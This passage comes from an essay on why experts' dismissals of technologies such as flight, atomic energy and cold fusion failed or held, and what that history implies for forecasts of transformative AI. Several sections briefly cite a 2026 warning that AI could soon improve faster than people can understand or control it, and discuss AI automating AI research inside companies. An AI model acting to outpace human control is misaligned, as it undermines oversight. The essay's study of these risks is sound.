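| Woolley, 1956, astronomy | That anyone would pay for space travel | The cost | Overlooked Cold War prestige | 13 |
| Hut, 1997, astrophysics | A computer winning at Go any time soon | Go programs were weak | Methods changed | 19 |
| Bush, 1945, engineering | An accurate 3,000-mile missile for "many years" | Nobody knew how to build one | None in the physics | 12 to 14 |
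| Lighthill, 1973, mathematics | A general-purpose robot | Possibilities multiply too fast | Covers only simple search | None after 53 |
| Koonin, 1989, nuclear physics | Cold fusion | Nuclei repel, and the neutrons were missing | None found | None after 37 |
| EmDrive's critics, 2006, physics | Thrust from a sealed cavity | It breaks conservation of momentum | None found | None after 20 |
| Wilson, 1950s, car manufacturing | A useful nuclear-powered bomber | It would fly, but badly | None found | None after about 70 |

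The shortest gap isn't in the table. A New York Times editorial of 10 December 1903, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), advised Langley to give up, and the Wrights flew a week later.

A short gap between a dismissal and the demonstration that refuted it is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was especially bad. Le Conte and Newcomb made much the same argument, but Le Conte's lasted 15 years and Newcomb's only two. The gap also depends on what counts as a demonstration. Fermi's reactor started up nine years after Rutherford's speech, but Britain's Calder Hall, the first nuclear power station on a commercial scale, opened 23 years after it. Clarke thought that without the war it might have taken most of a century.

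Many of the failed dismissals would have been correct if they had included a modest time limit. Anyone who said in 1920 that no rocket would reach the Moon within twenty years was right, even if they also believed that rockets needed air to push against. In 1842 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, told the British government that Charles Babbage's mechanical computer was "worthless". Telling Babbage that it would not be built in his lifetime would have been good advice. His principles were sound, but according to Clarke nobody could then make the parts precisely enough, and automatic computers did not arrive until electronics made them possible about a century later.

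### Clarke's two failures and his first law

Clarke divides mistaken dismissals into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell are among his examples. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a crucial fact that is still undiscovered.

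Clarke puts Rutherford in the second group, along with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never know the chemical make-up of the stars. By the 1860s astronomers were working it out with the spectroscope, which spreads starlight into its colours and shows the pattern each element leaves. Clarke faults Comte only for saying "never", not for failing to foresee the instrument.

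The scheme fits some of the cases badly. Clarke describes failure of nerve as a kind of cowardice, but he also says that Newcomb didn't understand aerodynamics, which is ignorance. Rutherford, if the newspapers reported him correctly, did allow for new discoveries by limiting his remark to the knowledge of the day. Woolley in 1956 misjudged what governments would pay for. He didn't ignore any physics or need an undiscovered fact. In Cherwell's case, hundreds of people knew the decisive fact, but they were in Germany and keeping it secret.

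A bigger limitation is that Clarke sorts only dismissals that have already failed. In 1989 a supporter of cold fusion could have accused Koonin of failing to imagine an undiscovered effect in palladium. Clarke's categories give no way of telling whether that accusation was fair.

In his first law, Clarke predicts that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong". Clarke jokes that in physics, mathematics and astronautics "elderly" means over thirty, so the law doesn't cover Woolley, who was 29 when he dismissed interplanetary travel in Nature (1936). Under the same law, cold fusion should almost certainly have been possible, because Martin Fleischmann was 61 and a Fellow of the Royal Society when he announced it. The law also can't hold for dismissals in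 general if most proposals are hopeless, since scientists of any age are usually right to reject hopeless proposals.

Clarke also claims that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. The nuclear-powered aircraft was probably possible, but the United States failed to build one in 15 years of trying. Clarke could reply that the country didn't want it enough, but if that reply is allowed, no failure could count against his claim.

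Forecasters who avoid failures of nerve risk predicting too much. In *The Shape of the Future*, a 1963 review of Clarke's book, Michael Crichton, later a novelist, noted that Clarke looked fifty years ahead and foresaw immortality, artificial life, interstellar probes and meetings with extraterrestrials. Crichton added that Clarke wasn't always serious. By 2013, people had neither achieved immortality nor met extraterrestrials. The prediction of interstellar probes was perhaps a success, because Voyager 1 had left the region dominated by the Sun's particles in 2012.

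### Five warning signs

The most useful sign of a failed dismissal is that the critic has ruled out one design and concluded that every design will fail. Eight of the eleven failed dismissals do this. Preece was right about the low-resistance lamps of the time, but Edison used high-resistance lamps. Newcomb considered only enlarged copies of a small machine, and Cherwell considered only solid fuel. Rutherford is a borderline case, because some reports say he limited his remark to one method.

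None of the three sound dismissals has this fault. The case against the EmDrive, for example, applies to a sealed cavity of any shape, so a new shape doesn't help. A reader can therefore test a dismissal by asking whether its argument would still hold if the inventor changed the design. The test doesn't work for the 1920 editorial, whose error applied to rockets of any design, or for Woolley's remark about money. Lighthill's argument does have the fault, but the robot he doubted still doesn't exist, so failing the test doesn't prove that a dismissal's conclusion is false.

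Critics of flight rarely ignored birds, but they argued that birds didn't prove machines could fly. According to the October 1903 editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a bird that needs to fly keeps trying until it can, whereas a machine is passive matter. This is poor biology, and it overlooks the engineers, who also keep trying. Newcomb treated the condor as close to the upper size limit for flight. He missed a better existence proof, Hiram Maxim's four-ton machine, which had lifted itself off its track seven years before he wrote.

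Supporters of failed technologies can point to existence proofs too. Physicists had known since the 1950s that hydrogen nuclei can fuse at room temperature if a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, pulls them together. But making the muons takes more energy than the fusion gives back, and this kind of fusion is no evidence that palladium can make nuclei fuse. The US Navy had a working nuclear submarine by 1955, but that didn't help the case for a nuclear aircraft, because a submarine can carry heavy shielding much more easily. An existence proof refutes a critic only if it has the property the critic calls impossible. Maxim's machine showed, as birds could not, that something weighing much more than 300 pounds could lift itself.

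Most of the failed critics were speaking outside their own fields, and astronomers appear often among them. But this is a poor guide to whether a dismissal is sound. Preece and Rutherford were wrong despite being leading specialists, while Charles Wilson, who was right about the nuclear bomber, had run General Motors. In his 1901 article, Newcomb was also right about two other subjects outside astronomy. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain with explosives, which he thought made no more sense than using dynamite to raise the tide in New York Harbor. He also wrote that a steerable balloon would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same weight, and could not become an ordinary way to move passengers and freight. Airships carried passengers until the 1930s but never became ordinary transport.

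A critic's field is even less useful for telling sound dismissals from failed ones when a technology is new, because most of the specialists are building it and nearly all the critics, right or wrong, are outsiders.

Critics who treat current technology as fixed often say so openly. In March 1869, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* concluded that people would not fly until someone discovered a stronger and lighter material. Most of the materials in the Wrights' Flyer were already on sale by then. The magazine was partly right, though, because the Flyer's engine had an aluminium crankcase, and aluminium was far too expensive in 1869.

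The astronomer William Pickering made a more precise version of this mistake a few years after the first flights. Clarke quotes his calculation that if 30 horsepower gives 40 miles per hour, then 100 miles per hour would require 470 horsepower. Power does rise with the cube of speed, and 30 × (100/40)³ is about 469. But the cube law holds only if the aeroplane's design stays the same. In 1912 the French pilot Jules Védrines passed 100 miles per hour in a more streamlined machine with about 140 horsepower.

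Critics of the nuclear aircraft also assumed that the shielding would stay heavy, and they were right. Stopping gamma rays takes a certain amount of mass in their path, so better workmanship could not make the shield much lighter. Critics can safely treat a limit as fixed if it comes from physical law rather than from the current state of engineering.

The last sign is a shift between "impossible" and "not worth it". Newcomb and the October 1903 editorial both shifted from whether anyone could build a flying machine to whether it would be worthwhile. A critic who can prove that something is impossible doesn't need to discuss its cost, just as nobody needs to argue that a perpetual motion machine would be expensive.

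When Wilson dismissed the nuclear bomber, he separated the question of whether it could be built from whether it was worth building. Critics who make this distinction can still be wrong. Crichton accepted that satellites might relay the 1964 Tokyo Olympics, but asked who in New York would stay up until three to watch an event held at noon in Japan. Noon in Japan would have been late evening in New York. Other people can also confuse the two questions later, as when they remember Woolley's remark about the cost of space travel as a claim that it was impossible.

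All five signs come from people looking back at cases whose outcomes they already knew. It is much easier to see that Preece had considered only one kind of lamp after Edison has made another. There are also only three sound dismissals to test the signs on. Suppose a sign is worthless and turns up at random in half of all dismissals. It has a 1 in 8 chance of being absent from all three, and someone who tries five such signs has a 49% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. A fair test would use raters who didn't know how each technology had turned out. Such raters would be impossible to find for aeroplanes, but not for obscure proposals in old engineering journals.

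### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an argument with none of these signs may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how this limits confidence in its conclusion. They were writing about scientific reports that give a tiny probability of catastrophe. If X means that the event happens and A that the argument is sound, then

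P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's overall estimate is about a thousand times the report's. Nearly all of the risk in the reader's estimate comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed.

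If a critic's argument that a machine is impossible is sound, the machine can't work, so any chance of success comes from the argument being flawed. Suppose the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the machine has a 20% chance of working within fifty years. The overall chance is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. To justify a figure of one in a million, the critic would need a better argument or separate reasons to think the machine would fail anyway. The possibility of a flawed argument also limits how confident enthusiasts can be of success.

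Nobody knows how often impossibility arguments are flawed, but mistakes in published science are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

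"Probing the Improbable" divides mistakes into those of calculation, model and theory. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the general physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

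Most of the failed dismissals in the table came from poor models or incomplete theories, not mistakes of calculation. Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell did sound arithmetic on poor models, and Rutherford's theory lacked fission. These two kinds of error are close to Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination, but identifying them doesn't require guessing about the critic's character. The pattern suggests that asking what a critic has left out is more useful than checking the critic's arithmetic.

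A second argument can reduce the doubt considerably. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. In the same example, the machine's chance of working falls from 1% to 0.05%. The two arguments against cold fusion, one from the repulsion between nuclei and one from the missing neutrons, weren't fully independent, because a single unknown effect in palladium might have undermined both. But the neutron argument relied on measurements, so it gave some protection against a gap in the theory.

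The correction matters most when the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't. An investor in the EmDrive would lose the money whether the chance of success was one in a million or one in a billion.

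## Arguing from past dismissals to near-term transformative AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, treats Rutherford's "moonshine" speech as a warning to people who dismiss advanced AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell tells how Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of a neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours later, taking atomic energy from impossible to more or less solved. Russell argues that human-level AI also needs new ideas and that nobody can predict when someone will have them, so it would be reckless to assume that nobody will.

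Russell makes Szilard's idea sound more complete than it was, since Szilard did not yet know which element would work. This hardly weakens the argument, because in 1933 the leading authority on the nucleus did not foresee that the main idea was a day away, or that the missing discovery would come in about five years. Russell did not conclude that human-level AI was close. His rough guess in the book was eighty years, longer than most AI researchers expected.

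### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a longer version of the argument in 2017, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most or all mental tasks. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded to the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% did. Yudkowsky thinks the students who did nothing were more afraid of looking foolish than of being wrong about the fire. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it. He argues that AGI will have no equivalent, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is close.

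Yudkowsky's main historical claim is that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people building them. He cites Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 expected to wait fifty years, and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 gave a chain reaction a 10% chance. He thinks that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. He also argues that progress depends on the people who know most, so a researcher with average knowledge is poorly placed to predict it. By late 1942 Fermi knew his reactor was nearly ready, but a physicist outside the project did not.

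These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Yudkowsky picked two people who succeeded, and inventors who said "fifty years" and were right are much harder to find in history books. Fermi was also doubtful rather than certain, since he put the chance at 10%.

Yudkowsky also argues that researchers judge the future by how hard their work is today. In 2017 he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He thinks Rutherford made the same mistake because splitting atoms was so laborious in 1933. That seems unfair to Rutherford, who based his doubts on how much energy the experiments used, not on how laborious they were.

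Yudkowsky's essay describes a conference where leading AI researchers agreed on stage that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. He took the silence as a sign that their confidence about the distant future did not come from a worked-out model of progress.

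Both answers seem to have been right. The best score on Winograd schemas reached about 90% only in 2019, after the two years had passed. So the specialists could make good short-term forecasts when pressed, though anyone who thought the puzzles would take decades was badly wrong.

Researchers would probably find the question harder now. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Some of them expect AI to surpass people at every mental task before long but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before", like the students who stayed in the smoke-filled room.

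### Why the old cases don't show that AI is near

Yudkowsky adds that people also said "fifty years" when the wait was that long. His argument therefore supports only the weak conclusion that an expert's confident dismissal is poor evidence that AGI is far away. It does not show that AGI, or transformative AI, is near.

Even if experts often dismiss ideas that turn out to be right, their dismissal can still be evidence against an idea, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 20% before hearing from any experts, and that experts would dismiss the idea 95% of the time if it were wrong and 80% of the time if it were right. By Bayes' theorem, their dismissal should lower the estimate to about 17%. If the experts were better judges, and would dismiss the idea only 30% of the time if it were right, the estimate should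 fall to about 7%.

Newcomb, Rutherford and the other mistaken critics are a reason to think that experts resemble the first group more than the second, and so to stay close to 20%. They would justify an estimate above 20% only if experts dismissed technologies more often when those technologies were near than when they were distant, and the cases give no reason to believe that. The cases also cannot establish whether 20% was a sensible starting estimate, which depends on evidence about AI.

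### Failed promises

A sceptic can answer a list of failed dismissals with a list of failed promises, such as Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a much older example. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of accelerating progress, which he later extended to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

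Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about how history works than about technology. They distinguish those who think the change is inevitable, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, from those who think it merely likely, and say that the first group has much more to prove. The lists of failed promises and failed dismissals support this distinction. They give us reason to distrust anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable or rules it out, but they are little help in choosing between a 10% and a 60% probability.

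### Brooks's Moon

Enthusiasts like to compare AI's critics to people who denied that aeroplanes could fly. Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, accepts the comparison with flight but likens human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. In this analogy, AI researchers spent the decades after 1956 in balloons, kites and gliders, until deep learning, the training of large neural networks, gave them an engine light enough for powered flight. Brooks expects today's AI to change the world, as aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel. But reaching the Moon requires inventing a rocket, which works on different principles, rather than improving an aeroplane.

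Brooks admits to having held the belief before finding the analogy. The analogy is useful because it shows that success with one method can be little evidence that the method will achieve a harder goal. Many specialists have also doubted current methods. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

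But Brooks also concludes that human-level intelligence will be out of reach for "a long, long time", and the need for a new method isn't enough to show that. Reaching the Moon did require a new method, the rocket. Goddard was measuring the exhaust speeds of his rockets within thirteen years of the Wrights' first flight, and people landed on the Moon 66 years after it.

Brooks expects a long wait because nobody knows how deep AI's "gravity well" is. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, gravity at the surface would be twice as strong, and Brooks thinks today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. Escape speed would also double. By the rocket equation, the ideal nitroglycerine rocket, which has to start at 24 times its final mass to escape the real Earth, would then have to start at about 580 times. If the Earth had four times its diameter, the figure would be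 about 330,000.

This illustrates well how much can depend on one unknown number. But it also undermines Brooks's own forecast, because someone who doesn't know how deep the well is can't say that the climb will take a long time.

A reader of Brooks's post objected that nothing lies between the Earth and the Moon, whereas many useful things should lie between today's AI and a human mind. The reader preferred to compare AI with the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force. Chemists gradually learned to make increasingly complex molecules, and AI's progress since 2020 has looked more like that than like a trip to the Moon. Still, Richard Woolley warned in 1936 that an analogy with the aeroplane "may be misleading", and his warning applies to the analogy with chemistry too.

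### Unreliable machines and slow institutions

Gary Marcus objects to short timelines mainly because AI is unreliable. He argues that neural networks still fail in unfamiliar situations, and that making them larger won't fix this. Unlike most of the researchers on Yudkowsky's panel, Marcus has been willing to name tasks he expects AI to fail at. In 2022, he listed five that he said it would not manage in 2029. An enthusiast can reply that unreliable agents have already done remarkable things in mathematics, where a computer can check every step, but Marcus's objection still applies to work that nobody can check easily.

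Kapoor and colleagues could accept nearly everything Yudkowsky says about sudden progress and still expect society to change slowly. They sort opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. They say many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and want to reform the institutions that cause delay.

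The errors of Newcomb and Bickerton don't count against this view, because Kapoor and colleagues aren't denying that the technology will work. A better historical test is how long working inventions took to have large effects, and for atomic energy that time differed greatly between power and weapons. Britain opened its first commercial-scale nuclear power station almost fourteen years after Fermi's reactor first ran, but the United States bombed Hiroshima only three weeks after it tested the first bomb. An electricity supplier had to build a plant that could run safely for decades, whereas using the bomb required only one government that already wanted to do so.

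Kapoor and colleagues are therefore probably right about hospitals and courts, where many people have to change how they work. Their argument is weaker where a few organisations can act alone, as armies and AI companies can. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If AI speeds up AI research inside a company, it can do so before the rest of society adopts it.

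Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can do such research yet. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that, just before AGI arrived, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers. The criticism from Kapoor and colleagues closely resembles the one he predicted, but this is little evidence that AGI is near, since sceptics would also say this if AGI were fifty years away.

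### How closely AI resembles the earlier cases

The human brain is an ordinary physical object that uses about 20 watts, so it shows that human-level thought breaks no law of physics, just as birds showed that flight didn't. A sceptic can still claim that living cells do something that computers can't. The AI proofs of 2026 are better evidence against this claim than the brain is because computers produced them, just as Hiram Maxim's machine of 1894 was better evidence against Newcomb's view than any bird. But Maxim's machine could only lift itself, not balance, and nine more years passed before anyone made a controlled, powered flight. AI could also be missing something that mathematics doesn't require.

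Another difference from the early cases is that AI's critics have no widely accepted impossibility argument. Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell all offered calculations that others could check. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no computer can match human understanding, but few AI researchers accept his argument.

The pseudonymous newsletter writer theahura (2026) says in *AI is not a normal technology* that they have yet to hear why AI couldn't do any given thing that a person can. They suggest a general method of paying people to record themselves doing a task and adding the recordings to the next training run. This is plausible for tasks that many people already do in much the same way, but less convincing for rare emergencies or discoveries nobody has made. More importantly, the lack of an impossibility argument supports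 only a claim that something is feasible, and the nuclear-powered bomber was never built even though nobody had a good argument that it was impossible.

#### Measuring progress without knowing the distance

AI forecasters also have regular measurements of progress, which earlier critics and enthusiasts mostly lacked. One is METR's time horizon for software tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) revised two estimates of its doubling time, Daniel Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland's to 4.5. They were forecasting an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

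Such dates depend heavily on their assumptions. In May 2026 the longest horizon at 80% reliability was about 3.1 hours. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder might need a horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Getting there would take a little over nine doublings, or about three years at four months each. Kokotajlo had earlier assumed a three-year horizon, which would take about five years to reach at the slower doubling time. Reaching even the one-year horizon by mid-2028 would require a doubling time of less than three months.

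In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and also use revenue. Goddard was in a much better position than AI forecasters, who can measure how fast AI is improving but don't know how much further it has to improve. He knew how fast a rocket had to go to escape the Earth, so when he measured an exhaust speed he could calculate how much fuel he needed.

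#### Experts who predict instead of deny

The biggest difference from the earlier cases is that many leading experts now predict transformative AI. The argument that expert dismissals carry little weight is less relevant when fewer experts are dismissing the technology.

Whether experts' predictions are good evidence depends on how often they make such predictions wrongly. In the invented example, the chance that experts don't dismiss transformative AI is 20% if it is within ten years and 5% if it isn't. Learning that they no longer dismiss it should then raise the estimated probability that it is within ten years from 20% to 50%. But AI researchers have a history of promising too much. If the chance that they don't dismiss it when it is further away is 15% instead of 5%, the estimate should rise only to 25%.

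Some of the boldest predictions come from people with money at stake, such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, whose companies need investors to believe in rapid progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts their forecasts with the average expert's view. Their financial interest is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make them wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little progress.

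Money is also a poor explanation for *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. It warns that AI could soon begin to improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development, which could one day slow their own employers. Asking for the means to slow a product's development would be an unusual way to advertise it, even though a warning about its power can work as advertising. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to help "establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Yudkowsky said that a fire alarm creates common knowledge in this way, though the statement hasn't persuaded everyone to act.

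### What surveys of experts say

The largest survey of AI researchers was conducted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, it covered 2,778 people who had presented work at leading AI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That date was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

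The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In answers to a separate question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yudkowsky had pointed out the same inconsistency in an earlier survey of 352 researchers, whose answers were 44 years for tasks and 121 for occupations. The researchers evidently had no settled date in mind, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that nobody can have a track record in predicting AGI.

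In its April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its specialists about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median specialist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

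Multiplying these figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions.

The institute also asked how much AI would have changed society by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. On average, specialists gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, at level 8. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, for changes as large as the rise of humans. So they saw about a one in three chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture within fourteen years, which is close to what "transformative AI" means. Some of them must think AI could change society that much without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

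Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for specialists and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The survey closed before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, so newer answers might be higher.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, based on 2025 interviews with 25 people, found university researchers more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, but they also have more to gain from success and probably chose their jobs partly because they believed in it. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of AI's most severe and urgent risks.

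### Two current statements taken apart

Sceptics and enthusiasts can seem to contradict each other when they are making different kinds of claims. The table compares the position Kapoor and colleagues published in November 2026 with Amodei's forecast at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

| Claim | Kapoor and colleagues | Amodei |
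|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | AI can transform society, though agents can't yet do open-ended AI research | AI can outdo almost everyone at almost everything |
| Timing | Effects will come at the speed of human and organisational change | By the end of 2027 |
| Worth | Potentially broad benefits, if institutions adapt | Nothing in this remark |

Both statements could be true. AI could outperform almost everyone by the end of 2027 while hospitals and governments took another twenty years to make full use of it. Amodei's forecast is much easier to score because it has a deadline about a year away, but "almost all things" is ambiguous. The forecast will almost certainly fail if the phrase includes plumbing and nursing, and has a better chance if it covers only work on a computer.

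Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by assuming that what they expect in six months will take six to eighteen. Applying this rule to Amodei's two to three years gives a date between 2027 and early 2034. Todd derived the rule from forecasts over a much shorter period, so it may not work over several years.

Kapoor and colleagues don't say when AI will transform society, so nothing that happens in the next few years could clearly refute their claim about timing. Their claim about open-ended research is easier to test. They plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models, and the claim would weaken if reviewers started accepting the papers.

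### Preparing without knowing the date

A separate argument for preparing early doesn't require anyone to believe that transformative AI is near. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* illustrates it with an example from Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who preferred to wait should have a schedule showing what to start and when, and he thinks that people without one are just procrastinating.

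The aliens' arrival date is known, whereas AI's is not, so the argument also needs to deal with probability. Suppose that preparing costs C whether or not transformative AI arrives, and that if it does arrive, the preparation prevents harm worth B. If p is the chance that it arrives in time for the preparation to matter, preparing is worthwhile when

p × B > C, or p > C/B

If the benefit is fifty times the cost, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. A specialist who puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at 20% should make the same decision as an enthusiast who puts it at 80%. But for a measure that costs 30 and prevents harm worth 50, the threshold is 60%, and the two should disagree. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the tools to slow AI development, without asking anyone to slow it now. The distinction matters here because developing the tools would cost far less than using them.

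The argument is weakest at B, because early preparation may not help. Goddard spent years on a multiple-charge powder rocket before he turned to liquid fuel, and almost none of its loading machinery was useful afterwards. Safety researchers who study today's AI could similarly waste their work if a different kind of system replaces it. Yudkowsky answers that people should spend at least two hours looking for something useful before deciding there is nothing to do. His answer justifies those two hours, but not a large research programme.

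Waiting would be better if a clear warning were sure to come in time. There was no such assurance with the long-range missiles that Vannevar Bush dismissed in 1945. With AI, the amount of warning needed depends on how long each measure takes to put in place. A company can add monitoring software in months, but an international agreement might take many years to negotiate, so governments have more reason to start early on the agreement.

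Delay can also do harm. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI whatever its source. Some of this work would be worthwhile even if transformative AI never came. For instance, a hospital that secures its computers against AI-driven attacks is also safer from ordinary criminals.
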